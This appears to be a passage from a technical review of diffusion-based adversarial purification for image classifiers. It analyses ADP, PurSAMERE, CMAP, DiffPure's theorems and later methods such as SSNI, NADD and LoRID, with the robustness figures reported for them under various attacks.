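With their setting of $\lambda = 0.05$, each step covers a twentieth of the remaining distance to $\mu$, and 45 steps cover about 90% of it. The parameterisation does not affect this movement, because multiplying the network's output by a constant would divide the estimate of $\sigma_t$ by the same constant and leave the product $\alpha_t s(x_t)$ unchanged.

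ADP sets its step size with a damped form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. It measures how fast the score changes along the score's own direction, extrapolates to the point where the score would be zero, and moves the image 5% of the way there. In a Gaussian, the score is zero only at the centre.

### ADP's results

Yoon and colleagues tested ADP with an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, using perturbations of up to 8/255. Accuracy was 86.14% on clean images and 70.01% under BPDA with EOT, when the attacker averaged each gradient over 15 noise draws. More BPDA steps made little difference (69.71%), but more noise draws lowered robust accuracy from 76.46% with one draw per gradient to 67.60% with 50, and it had not clearly levelled off.

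The noise level mattered a great deal:

| Added noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacker ignores the purifier (%) | BPDA with EOT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35 | 66.94 | 6.08 |
| 0.10 | 93.09 | 87.13 | 41.06 |
| 0.15 | 90.36 | 86.34 | 57.73 |
| 0.25 | 86.14 | 83.93 | 70.01 |
| 0.40 | 77.41 | 75.80 | 69.67 |

At $\sigma = 0.1$, ADP's accuracy looks excellent against an attacker who ignores the purifier, but it falls by more than half against one who accounts for it. Raising $\sigma$ above 0.25 lowers clean accuracy without any benefit.

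Without added noise, clean accuracy was 90.60%. Robust accuracy was 76.87% under BPDA, apparently better than with noise, but only 47.6% under an attack called SPSA. Instead of using gradients, SPSA runs the whole system on many pairs of slightly altered images and estimates the slope from the differences in the loss. An attacker with less information should not do better than one with more, so the BPDA figure was high mostly because the identity function approximated the purifier's derivative poorly. With noise added, robust accuracy under SPSA was 80.80%, although the fresh noise in every run also makes the slope harder to estimate.

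Yoon and colleagues found that ADP's adaptive step size worked poorly without added noise, so they tuned the steps by hand for the version without it. The Gaussian assumption may explain why. An image with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.25 differs from a clean image by something close to an isotropic Gaussian, so a single width describes the neighbourhood fairly well, but no single width does so for a nearly clean image.

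Yoon and colleagues also tried purifying only suspicious images. Attacked images usually had a longer score vector than clean ones, so a threshold on its length could separate many of them. This raised clean accuracy to 95.74%, with 69.85% accuracy under BPDA with EOT. But the threshold is an obvious target for attackers, and attacks that also reduced the score's length produced images that were harder to tell from clean ones.

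In *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked ADP using gradients from the purification process itself and measured 33.48%, compared with the earlier figure of 70%.

### Contraction when the variances differ

Data near a manifold vary a lot along it and very little across it, so a Gaussian with equal variances is a poor local picture even where the manifold is flat. A better one has a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each direction $i$. In this section's remaining formulas the score is the true gradient of the log-density, without ADP's extra factor. Its component in direction $i$ is $-(x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i^2$, and a step of size $h$ along it gives

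$$x_i - \mu_i \;\longmapsto\; \Big(1-\frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)(x_i-\mu_i).$$

The centre cancels when we subtract one point from another, so the step multiplies the distance between any two points by the same factor. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) call the ratio of the distance after purification to the distance before it the *compression rate*, which is below 1 when purification brings the points closer together.

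Take two directions, with variance 1 along the manifold and 0.01 across it. This is roughly what a straight line of data looks like after blurring with noise of standard deviation 0.1. With $h = 0.005$ the factors are 0.995 along the line and 0.5 across it. An attacker adds the perturbation $(0.3, 0.3)$ to a clean point. After ten steps, the difference between the purified attacked point and the purified clean point is

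$$(0.3\times0.995^{10},\; 0.3\times0.5^{10}) \approx (0.285,\; 0.0003).$$

The off-manifold component has practically gone, and 95% of the on-manifold component is still there.

Running the purifier for longer does not solve the problem. After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the on-manifold component remains, but the gap between any two clean images has shrunk by the same factor. All images are then close to the centre, and the differences between a cat and a dog have almost disappeared. Larger steps do not help either, because once $h$ exceeds $2\times0.01$, the factor across the manifold falls below $-1$ and the off-manifold component grows with each step.

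ADP's assumption of equal variances does little harm at first in this example. At $(0.3, 0.3)$ from the centre, the score is $(-0.3, -30)$, almost entirely off-manifold. ADP therefore measures a variance close to 0.01 from its trial step, and each step shrinks the off-manifold component by 5% and the on-manifold component by only 0.05%. When the off-manifold component has almost gone, the remaining score points along the manifold. The measured variance then rises, the steps become tens of times longer, and ADP starts to pull the image towards the centre, so good results depend on stopping before this happens.

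High dimension makes contraction look stronger than it is. Suppose that 40 of 3,072 directions lie along the manifold, with the same two variances as before. A random perturbation is nearly all off-manifold, so the first step multiplies its size by 0.51. By the sixth step, what remains is nearly all on-manifold, and the factor is 0.97. If an attacker puts the whole perturbation along the manifold, the factor is 0.995 from the first step. Averaging over random perturbations therefore gives very little information about the directions that purification handles worst.

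Yuezhang and Wei tracked a random perturbation through a real diffusion model and saw the same general pattern, with strong contraction early in the reverse process and little at the end. But the way the rate changed in between differed systematically from the Gaussian prediction. They conclude that a Gaussian may not approximate the distribution of images well close to the manifold, and leave open what would.

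For a density that is not Gaussian, the derivative of the score determines how a step changes small displacements, as the variances do for a Gaussian. If that derivative has eigenvalue $\ell$ in some direction, a step multiplies a small displacement in that direction by $1 + h\ell$. For a Gaussian, $\ell = -1/\sigma_i^2$, which is negative and the same everywhere. In general, $\ell$ varies from place to place, and where it is positive, nearby points move apart. Yuezhang and Wei found contraction on average in the diffusion models they tested, and infer that the score converges in most areas of image space, though probably not around every image.

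### Between two modes

The simplest place where points move apart is the gap between two classes. In the two-point example from the first section, let $-1$ and $+1$ be different classes and set $\sigma = 0.2$. The denoised estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde{x}] = \tanh(\tilde{x}/\sigma^2) = \tanh(25\,\tilde{x}).$$

An input at $-0.05$ therefore becomes $-0.85$, whatever its true class. This would be reasonable if Gaussian noise had put the input there, since $-1$ would then be about twelve times as likely as $+1$ to be the source. But an attacker who starts from $+1$ and can move the point by 1.05 will choose such a position deliberately, so those odds no longer apply.

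A second input at $+0.05$ becomes $+0.85$. Denoising has widened the gap between the two inputs from 0.1 to 1.7, a factor of 17. Close to either data point, the same score field strongly shrinks the gap between inputs. A Gaussian fitted near $-1$ describes the field well there but does not capture the expansion near 0.

Taken literally, ADP's step-size formula returns a negative step everywhere within 0.09 of the midpoint. At $-0.05$, for example, the score is about $-20$, pointing towards $-1$, but its derivative is about $+150$, which a Gaussian could match only with a negative variance. The negative step moves the point away from $-1$ towards 0, where the score is zero because the density is at a local minimum. Newton's method can find any zero of the score, and only the Gaussian assumption guarantees that the zero is a peak of the density.

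Adding noise first usually moves the point out of this narrow strip. Noise of standard deviation 0.2 moves an input at $-0.05$ to the negative side in 60% of runs and to the positive side in the rest. The average over runs then favours $-1$, which is wrong if the input came from $+1$.

### Curved manifolds

A Gaussian has the same directions of high and low variance everywhere, but on a curved manifold those directions change from point to point. A Gaussian fitted at angle 0 on the unit circle of the previous section, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the manifold, approximates the manifold by its tangent line at that point. A clean point half a radian further round the circle lies 0.12 from that line, so the fitted score would pull it off the circle as if it had been attacked. The approximation is usable only over distances at which the circle is nearly straight.

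Inside the circle, denoising also magnifies small sideways displacements, as the previous section showed. No Gaussian can reproduce this, because Gaussian denoising always multiplies displacements along the manifold by a factor below 1. Outside the circle, denoising shrinks sideways displacements. Whether on-manifold perturbations grow or shrink therefore depends on which side of the manifold the attacker pushes the image, whereas the Gaussian factor is the same on both sides.

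### False zeros and PurSAMERE

ADP stops at a false zero of the learned score just as it would at a peak. A false zero is a point where the network's error cancels the true score. Yoon and colleagues tested an attack that pushes the image towards a small score while also trying to fool the classifier. Accuracy under this attack was 70.61%, no lower than under BPDA. This is weak evidence that false zeros are harmless, because the attack computed the classifier gradient at the unpurified image, and ADP's added noise moves the image away from any zero the attacker has found.

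*PurSAMERE* (2026) replaces the search for a zero with a different objective. For a candidate image $x$, add noise, denoise the result in one step, and see how far it lands from $x$. The average squared distance, divided by $\sigma^2$, is the *expected reconstruction error*:

$$R(x;\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\Xi}\big\|\Xi + \sigma\, s(x+\sigma\Xi;\sigma)\big\|^2, \qquad \Xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

where $s(\cdot\,;\sigma)$ is the score at noise level $\sigma$. For small $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions it expands to

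$$R(x;\sigma) = d + \sigma^2\|s(x)\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(x) + O(\sigma^3).$$

The first term is constant, and the second is smallest where the score is zero. The third term, which ADP lacks, adds up the curvature of the log-density over all directions. This sum is negative at a peak and positive at a trough. In the two-point example, the score is zero at the midpoint and very nearly zero at both data points, but the sum of curvatures is $+600$ at the midpoint and $-25$ at the data points. Minimising $R$ therefore favours the data points. In many dimensions, minimising $R$ does not guarantee reaching a peak, because a saddle point that curves down steeply in most directions can also have a low total.

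To deal with false zeros, PurSAMERE also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique from network training. At each iteration it moves a fixed distance in the direction that makes $R$ worse, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point. This steers the search towards broad basins of low error, on the expectation that network errors mostly create narrow ones. The search stays within a set radius of the input. The noise samples are fixed in advance, so the whole purifier is deterministic.

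The accompanying theorem shows that the minimiser of $R$ approaches a local peak of the model's density exponentially fast as $\sigma$ shrinks. It requires the learned score to be exactly linear throughout a region around the peak and to decrease in every direction, which makes it the score of a Gaussian there. The theorem drops ADP's requirement of equal variances but keeps the local Gaussian assumption. The distance from the peak to the edge of the region must be at least $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest noise level the theorem covers. For CIFAR-10, this distance is 0.55 even for noise of 0.01.

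On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a search radius of 3, PurSAMERE reached 85.68% clean accuracy and 69.08% robust accuracy against 20 steps of BPDA by an attacker who knew the fixed noise samples. A radius of 2 raised clean accuracy to 91.18% but lowered robust accuracy to 48.17%. With 200 attack steps on 1,000 test images, robust accuracy at radius 3 was 67.9%, and it was similar under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks (66.9% and 63.9%). For comparison, PurSAMERE cites 16.8% for a DiffPure-type purifier whose attacker also knew the random draws.

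PurSAMERE's classifier was trained on purified images as well as ordinary ones, so part of the gain may come from the classifier. The figures for rival methods come from other papers, so the comparison also needs some care. More importantly, every white-box attack on PurSAMERE used BPDA with the identity function as the purifier's derivative. ADP without noise, also a deterministic purifier, scored 76.87% under that attack but only 47.6% under SPSA. PurSAMERE's evaluation includes neither SPSA nor an attack that differentiates through the search, so its accuracy under a stronger attack would probably be well below 69%.

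PurSAMERE does not solve the two-mode problem either. Starting from $-0.05$, it would move towards the nearer peak at $-1$, if the search radius allowed it, because its objective contains no information about the original class.

### Perturbations that are not Gaussian noise

An adversarial perturbation $\nu$ is not Gaussian noise, and adding Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the attacked image does not make $\nu$ Gaussian. The result, $x + \nu + \varepsilon$, is a noisy version of the attacked image $x + \nu$, not of the clean image $x$.

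The claim that the noise masks the perturbation rests on comparing their lengths. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a length of about 13.9, eight times the maximum of 1.74 for a perturbation within 8/255. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and its standard deviation along the direction of the perturbation is only 0.25. A shift of 1.74 is seven standard deviations, so the noise hides very little of it in that direction.

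Under the local Gaussian assumption, added noise would not remove any of the perturbation. If a clean image and its attacked version receive the same noise draw, the noise cancels in their difference, and each step multiplies that difference by $1-h/\sigma_i^2$, as it would without noise. Since ADP's results depend heavily on the noise level, the explanation must lie outside the assumption. The noise may move the image into a region where the network is more accurate, take it across bends in the density that a Gaussian does not have, or make the attacker's gradients less useful. The first of these benefits is specific to small perturbations. On ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur, which can be much larger, ADP did better on average without added noise.

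Zhang and colleagues start from the same mismatch, arguing that adversarial noise often differs so much from diffusion noise that a denoiser removes only the part that resembles the noise it was trained on. Their defence, CMAP, generates new images that resemble the input instead of denoising it. It uses a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that turns a vector of random noise into an image in a single deterministic pass. CMAP starts from ten random vectors and adjusts each over 200 iterations so that its image resembles the input in colour and local structure. The classifier then labels the ten images, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

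CMAP resembles Defense-GAN but uses a much more capable generator, a consistency model. That capability means the search over noise vectors can eventually reproduce the perturbation along with the picture, because each vector has as many components as the image has colour values. In CMAP's experiments, robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose and then fell sharply as the search continued. A penalty that keeps the mean and variance of the ten vectors close to those of the original random noise prevented the fall.

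The theorem that Zhang and colleagues offer in support of the penalty takes the Gaussian assumption to its limit. It supposes that all natural images together follow one isotropic Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_x^2 I)$. It then follows a clean image and its attacked version along the probability-flow equation to noise level $T$, and concludes that their noise vectors differ by a random term plus a shift proportional to the perturbation $\nu$. One isotropic Gaussian has no manifold and no classes, so the result cannot distinguish off-manifold perturbations from on-manifold ones. The proof also treats the score at each step as a fresh random draw, although the equation is deterministic. Solving the equation directly gives a difference with no random part:

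$$\hat{x}_T - x_T = \nu\,\sqrt{1+T^2/\sigma_x^2}.$$

The spread of the noise vectors, $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+T^2}$, has grown by the same factor, so the attacked image is exactly as far from the clean one, relative to that spread, as it was at the start. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect attacked images to have unusual noise vectors, and the case for the penalty depends on the experiments.

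CMAP's reported accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 test images is high, at 88.73% on clean images and, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 74.60% under PGD with EOT and 78.67% under AutoAttack. Those attacks took their gradients from an ordinary diffusion denoiser as a substitute for the search that CMAP runs. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly to 80.73%, which suggests that the substitute was poor. Every perturbation within the smaller budget is also available within the larger one, so an effective attack should have done more damage.

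They also designed an attack for CMAP that searches for adversarial images close to those the consistency model can generate. It lowered accuracy to 68%. But it is optimized to fool the classifier on the image before purification, so even this attack does not search directly for inputs that CMAP would purify into the wrong class.

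## Adding noise and then denoising: what the DiffPure theorems prove

Adding noise made a large difference to ADP, and the local Gaussian assumption does not explain why. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published a year after ADP, also starts by adding noise, and they proved two theorems about its effect. One shows that noise makes clean and attacked images statistically more alike. The other limits how far a purified image can be from the clean original. At the noise levels DiffPure uses, neither theorem implies that the purified image keeps its label.

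### How DiffPure works

DiffPure classifies an attacked image $x_a$ in three steps:

1. It noises the image to level $t^*$ in one jump, using the closed form from the first section.
2. It runs the reverse-time equation from $t^*$ back to 0 in steps of 0.001, using the learned score and drawing fresh noise at every step.
3. It passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

The value of $t^*$ means little without the noise schedule. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues took a ready-made diffusion model from the code library of *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), in which $\beta(t)$ rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) gives the same values and adds that the model represents colour values on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The total noise up to time $t$ is therefore

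$$\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds = 9.95\,t^2 + 0.1\,t,$$

which is 0.1095 at the CIFAR-10 setting of $t^* = 0.1$. That makes $\alpha = e^{-0.1095}$, or 0.896. Dividing out the shrinkage by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, DiffPure adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha} = 0.34$. On the 0-to-1 scale of the earlier sections this is 0.17, somewhat less than ADP's 0.25.

Lengths in this section use the $-1$ to 1 scale, so they are twice as large as before. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has length 3.48.

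### The original results

An attack on DiffPure needs a gradient through about a hundred network evaluations, and storing them all takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second stochastic differential equation and uses the same amount of memory for any number of steps. This let them run AutoAttack on 512 test images, averaging each gradient over 20 noise draws.

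| Test | Classifier | $t^*$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Best adversarially trained rival without extra data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 89.02 | 70.64 | 65.24 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 91.03 | 78.58 | 78.32 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 67.79 | 40.93 | 37.89 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 0.15 | 73.63 | 43.18 | 35.50 |

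DiffPure's advantage over adversarial training was larger against attacks that were not used in that training. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 70.9% under $\ell_2$ attacks of twice the usual size, and 55.0% under StAdv, which bends an image slightly instead of changing its colours. A network adversarially trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%, respectively.

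The AutoAttack figures were too high. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRID* that numerical errors in the adjoint method make the attack much weaker. Using PGD with EOT, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a robust accuracy of 47.98%, compared with 70.64% under AutoAttack, in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

### Why noise makes the distributions converge

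Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p_t\|q_t) = \int p_t(x)\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}\,dx,$$

is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. DiffPure's convergence theorem (Theorem 3.1) gives its rate of change:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D(p_t\|q_t) = -\frac{\beta(t)}{2}\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|^2dx \;\le\; 0.$$

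The integral is the average squared difference between the two scores, so the distributions keep converging until their scores are equal. Nie and colleagues conclude that enough noise will "wash out" the perturbation, and that for any threshold, some $t^*$ brings the divergence below it.

This property is not special to diffusion or to adversarial perturbations. The proof that Zollicoffer and colleagues give for noise added in discrete steps makes this easy to see. They expand the divergence between the joint distributions of $(x_t, x_{t+1})$ in two ways and obtain

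$$D(p_t\|q_t) = D(p_{t+1}\|q_{t+1}) + D\big(p(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\,\big\|\,q(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\big).$$

The left side has no second term because both distributions receive noise by the same rule. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the divergence cannot rise. The same argument works for any random process applied to both distributions. Greying out random pixels also reduces the divergence, and replacing every image with the same blank one reduces it to zero. The theorem would also hold if $p$ were photographs of dogs and $q$ photographs of cats. A fall in divergence therefore does not show whether the noise has removed the perturbation or the picture itself.

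The divergence also doesn't depend on labels. In a balanced dataset of cats and dogs, an attacker with no limit on how much they can change an image could replace every cat picture with a real dog picture and vice versa. The overall distribution of images would stay the same, so the divergence would be zero before any noise is added, but the classifier would get every image wrong.

The theorem also covers only the forward half of DiffPure. When Nie and colleagues replaced the reverse equation with the deterministic probability-flow equation, at the same $t^*$, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%. Both versions used the same forward noise, so convergence cannot explain the difference. They suggest that the deterministic version is easier to attack because it has less randomness.

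### From convergence to accuracy

A statement about labels has to follow individual images. Take a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x+\delta$. After noising, each becomes a Gaussian cloud with variance $1-\alpha$, and the two centres are $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\delta$ apart. The divergence between the clouds is

$$D = \frac{\alpha\|\delta\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)} = \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The reverse process and the classifier receive only the noised image, and no processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart. The chance of a correct label therefore differs between $x$ and $x+\delta$ by at most the total variation distance between the clouds, which is the largest gap in the probabilities they assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance:

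$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x) - \Pr(\text{correct}\mid x+\delta) \;\le\; \sqrt{D/2}.$$

This would be a strong guarantee if $D$ were small, because it would hold for every attacker, purifier and classifier, however inaccurate the learned score.

For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, $D = 3.48^2/(2\times0.34^2)$, or about 52. The bound on the added error is then $\sqrt{26}$, or 510 percentage points, which is uninformative because error can't rise by more than 100. Replacing Pinsker's inequality with the exact total variation distance between the clouds barely helps. That distance is $2\Phi(\|\delta\|/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and it comes to 0.9999997. Someone who had both images could tell which one a noised image came from and be wrong only about once in six million tries. The milder $\ell_2$ test at $t^* = 0.075$ has a divergence of 7.6,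 and even the exact distance there allows an attack to reduce accuracy by up to 95 points.

The divergence between the whole distributions $p_t$ and $q_t$ may be far below 52, since mixing thousands of images hides the differences between individual pairs. But as the cat-and-dog swap shows, a low divergence between the distributions would not guarantee that images keep their labels.

More noise eventually makes the guarantee informative. The last column of this table comes from DiffPure's other theorem, explained below.

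| $t^*$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Divergence per image | Most accuracy an attack can cost, by Pinsker | Noise term in the distance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 199 | no limit | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 52 | no limit | 28 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 4.0 | no limit | 101 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.52 | 51 points | 278 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 0.02 | 10 points | 1,387 |

Limiting the loss to ten points requires noise with a standard deviation of 17, on colour values that run from $-1$ to 1. Noise this strong leaves hardly anything of a small image to classify.

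A purifier may still work when the bound is uninformative. The noised image contains enough information to reveal the perturbation, but a good purifier might discard that information. Whether DiffPure does so depends on the reverse process.

### The bound on distance to the clean image

DiffPure's second theorem (Theorem 3.2) does include the reverse process. Suppose the learned score never exceeds $\tfrac12 C_s$ in length, and write $\gamma$ for half the total noise, $\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the purified image $\hat{x}$ then satisfies

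$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\rho + \gamma\,C_s,$$

where $C_\rho = \sqrt{2d+4\sqrt{d\log(1/\rho)}+4\log(1/\rho)}$ and $d$ is the number of colour values.

At $t^* = 0$ the last two terms vanish and the bound equals $\|\delta\|$, the distance between the attacked image and the clean one. Both terms grow with $t^*$, so the bound is smallest when DiffPure does nothing. It therefore doesn't show, for any value of $t^*$, that purification brings an image closer to the original.

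At $t^* = 0.1$, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the noise term is 27.7, eight times the length of the perturbation. The rule of thumb Yoon and colleagues used to choose ADP's noise level implies that two randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images are typically about 28 apart on this scale. The noise term alone would therefore allow DiffPure to return a different picture.

The score term adds to this. A noised image's score has length roughly $\sqrt{d/(1-\alpha)}$, or 172 at $t^* = 0.1$, so $C_s$ is at least 344 and the term is at least 19. The score is longest near the end of the reverse process, which increases the term further.

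The bound is so loose because of one step in the proof. Nie and colleagues separate the effect of the score from everything else and add the lengths of the two parts. But the score is what removes the noise, so the two parts mostly cancel. Adding their lengths counts denoising as a second source of error on top of the noise. (The proof also omits a factor inside the score term, which should be $(e^{\gamma}-1)C_s$; at $t^* = 0.1$ this changes it by about 3%.)

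Nie and colleagues read the two theorems as a trade-off, where $t^*$ must be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the image. This description is sensible, but the theorems do not show which $t^*$ achieves this balance, because one does not involve class labels and the other does not show that the purifier removes any of the perturbation.

### What the exact reverse process returns

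Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, give a more useful description. DensePure is a purifier that takes a vote over many reverse runs, and the next section covers its certificates. Suppose that the reverse process has the exact score and starts from the scaled input $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a$. By Bayes' rule, the density of its output is

$$P(\hat{x}=x\mid x_a) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

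The first factor favours images that are common in the data and the second favours images close to the input. The process samples at random from natural images near the input, weighted by both factors, rather than searching for the original. DiffPure adds noise before this process starts, so its second factor favours images close to $x_a+\sigma\varepsilon$.

The formula supports a strong form of the third premise of the manifold-restoring argument. The output density is zero wherever $p$ is zero, so every output is a natural image, even if the input is television static.

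If the manifold is flat, the squared distance from $x_a$ to a point $x$ on it is the squared distance from $x_a$ to its projection onto the manifold plus the squared distance from that projection to $x$. The first term is the same for every $x$, so normalising the density cancels it. The exact process therefore removes the off-manifold component of a perturbation completely at any noise level, but the on-manifold component shifts the centre of the distribution by its full length.

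This makes the accuracy guarantee more promising, because only the on-manifold component counts. In the autoencoder experiments described earlier, ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 were on average 5.59 times as long as their on-manifold component. Applying that ratio reduces the divergence from 52 to 1.7, and the exact limit on lost accuracy becomes 64 points. The guarantee is still weak, but noise now hides a good part of the remaining attack. The noise helps only if the second premise holds, because an attacker who puts the whole perturbation along the manifold brings the divergence back to 52.

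Xiao and colleagues also work out which label wins, for a simplified purifier that always returns the single most probable output. Let $x'$ be an image of another class. The purifier prefers the clean image $x$ to $x'$ exactly when

$$\delta^\top(x'-x) \;<\; \frac{\|x'-x\|^2}{2} + \sigma^2\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x')}.$$

If the two images are equally probable, the border lies halfway between them. Otherwise it moves towards the less probable image, and more noise moves it further. Applying the condition to every $x'$ with a wrong label gives a convex safe region around $x$. The safe region for a whole class is the union of the regions around all its images, because purification may turn an attacked image of a cat into an image of a different cat, which still gets the right label.

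Suppose $x'$ is 28 away and the attacker pushes straight towards it with the full perturbation of 3.48. At $t^* = 0.1$ the purifier is still more likely to return $x$ unless the log-density of $x'$ is higher by about 2,500, which is only 0.8 for each of the 3,072 colour values. At $t^* = 0.3$, a difference of 0.06 per value is enough to favour $x'$, or 0.08 without any attack. As the noise grows, density outweighs closeness to the input, so the purifier replaces unusual images with typical ones whether or not anyone has attacked them.

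These results assume the exact score. Xiao and colleagues state that the gap between the exact and learned processes equals the training loss, so a well-trained network should come close to the exact process. But that loss is an average, so it can be small even if the errors are large at inputs an attacker chooses. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) make this their main objection to the manifold argument, because an attack that follows gradients through the purifier can exploit errors in the score network.

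### Choosing the noise level

The experiments show the trade-off that the theorems leave open. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best values of $t^*$ were between 0.075 and 0.1 for attacks with a norm limit and 0.15 for StAdv.

The best $t^*$ also depends on the images and the classification task. On CelebA-HQ, a large set of face photographs, the DiffPure experiments used $t^*$ of 0.4 and 0.5 against perturbations of 16/255. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 hardly changed clean accuracy at detecting eyeglasses (93.87% to 93.77%) but lowered clean accuracy at detecting smiles by about two points (89.78% to 87.62%). Under BPDA with EOT, accuracy at $t^* = 0.5$ was 90.63% for eyeglasses and 59.12% for smiles. Detecting a smile depends more on fine detail, which noise destroys first.

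Zollicoffer and colleagues prove that some of this damage is unavoidable. They treat noising as a communication channel, where even the best receiver's error grows with the noise. For a Gaussian signal with variance 1, the minimum mean squared error is $1-\alpha$, which is 0.10 at $t^* = 0.1$ and 0.60 at $t^* = 0.3$. Three later purifiers try to avoid this limit in different ways.

### A noise level for each image

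Sun and colleagues give each image its own noise level. One of their examples is a photograph of a dog that DiffPure turned into a "frog" at its usual 100 steps but classified correctly at 60. Their method, SSNI, estimates how much noise an image needs from the length of its score, which grew with the size of the perturbation in their measurements. It averages the score over several low noise levels, because a single level gave worse robust accuracy. If $n(x)$ is the length of that average, the noise level is

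$$t(x) = \frac{t^*+b}{1+e^{-(n(x)-\mu)/\tau}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean length for 5,000 clean images, $\tau$ controls how sharply the level changes, and $b$ allows it to exceed $t^*$. An image with an average score length receives half the maximum.

On CIFAR-10, SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.71% to 93.29% and its robust accuracy under PGD with EOT from 47.98% to 48.63%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 68.23% to 70.25% and robust accuracy from 30.34% to 33.66%. With 512 test images, the sampling error on a robust accuracy near 48% is about two points, which is larger than the robust gain on CIFAR-10, so that experiment shows a gain only on clean images.

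That is to be expected from a method that avoids adding unnecessary noise to clean images. It improves the trade-off without making purification stronger. As with ADP's threshold, an attacker could try to keep the score's norm small, but Sun and colleagues included the choice of noise level in the system they attacked, and robust accuracy did not fall.

### Stronger noise with a correction

NADD adds noise with a standard deviation of 16, about 47 times DiffPure's. At that level the divergence per image is only 0.024, and Pinsker's inequality would limit the added error to 11 percentage points. But that much noise would destroy a CIFAR-10 image, so NADD uses the input again during the reverse process. Each step replaces a fraction $w$ of the current image with a target, which is the input plus a small random offset. The fraction shrinks as the noise falls, and the replacement stops at a noise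 level of 0.585.

The correction makes the image recognisable again, but it also invalidates the guarantee. Pinsker's bound requires that the purifier receive only the noised image, and the correction feeds in the attacked image again at every corrected step. In an experiment in *NADD*, robust accuracy was close to zero when the correction continued to the end, because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation along with the picture. GDMP, an earlier purifier that pulls its output towards the input, has the same weakness. It kept 0.39% accuracy on ImageNet in tests by Sun and colleagues.

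Most of NADD's protection therefore probably comes from the denoising after the correction stops. A noise level of 0.585 corresponds to $t^*$ of about 0.17 on DiffPure's schedule, close to the usual settings. But the large initial noise also helps. With the correction in place, robust accuracy rose as the initial noise increased to 16 and fell beyond that, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

NADD's theorem bounds how far the image is from the input when the correction stops. For the small distances that NADD aims for, the theorem requires each correction to replace more than 99% of the current image with the target. If the input is an attacked image, staying close to it does not show that the image has been restored.

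On CIFAR-10, NADD reached 90.22% clean accuracy and 59.52% under PGD with EOT, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure. On ImageNet, it reached 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% under AutoAttack, compared with 38.71% for DiffPure. NADD also uses a newer diffusion model that needs far fewer steps, so the noise schedule may not account for all of the improvement. NADD takes 29 steps and about one second per ImageNet image, compared with four seconds for DiffPure.

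### Many short passes

LoRID purifies an image in many short rounds of noising and denoising. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare one pass of $t$ steps with $L$ passes of $t/L$ steps each. They show that the error after the $L$ passes is at most $L$ times the smallest possible error of one short pass, plus $L$ times the network's own error, plus $\|\delta\|$.

Like DiffPure's distance bound, this bound includes the full length of the perturbation. It shows that short passes of noising and denoising damage the image less, but not whether they remove the attack.

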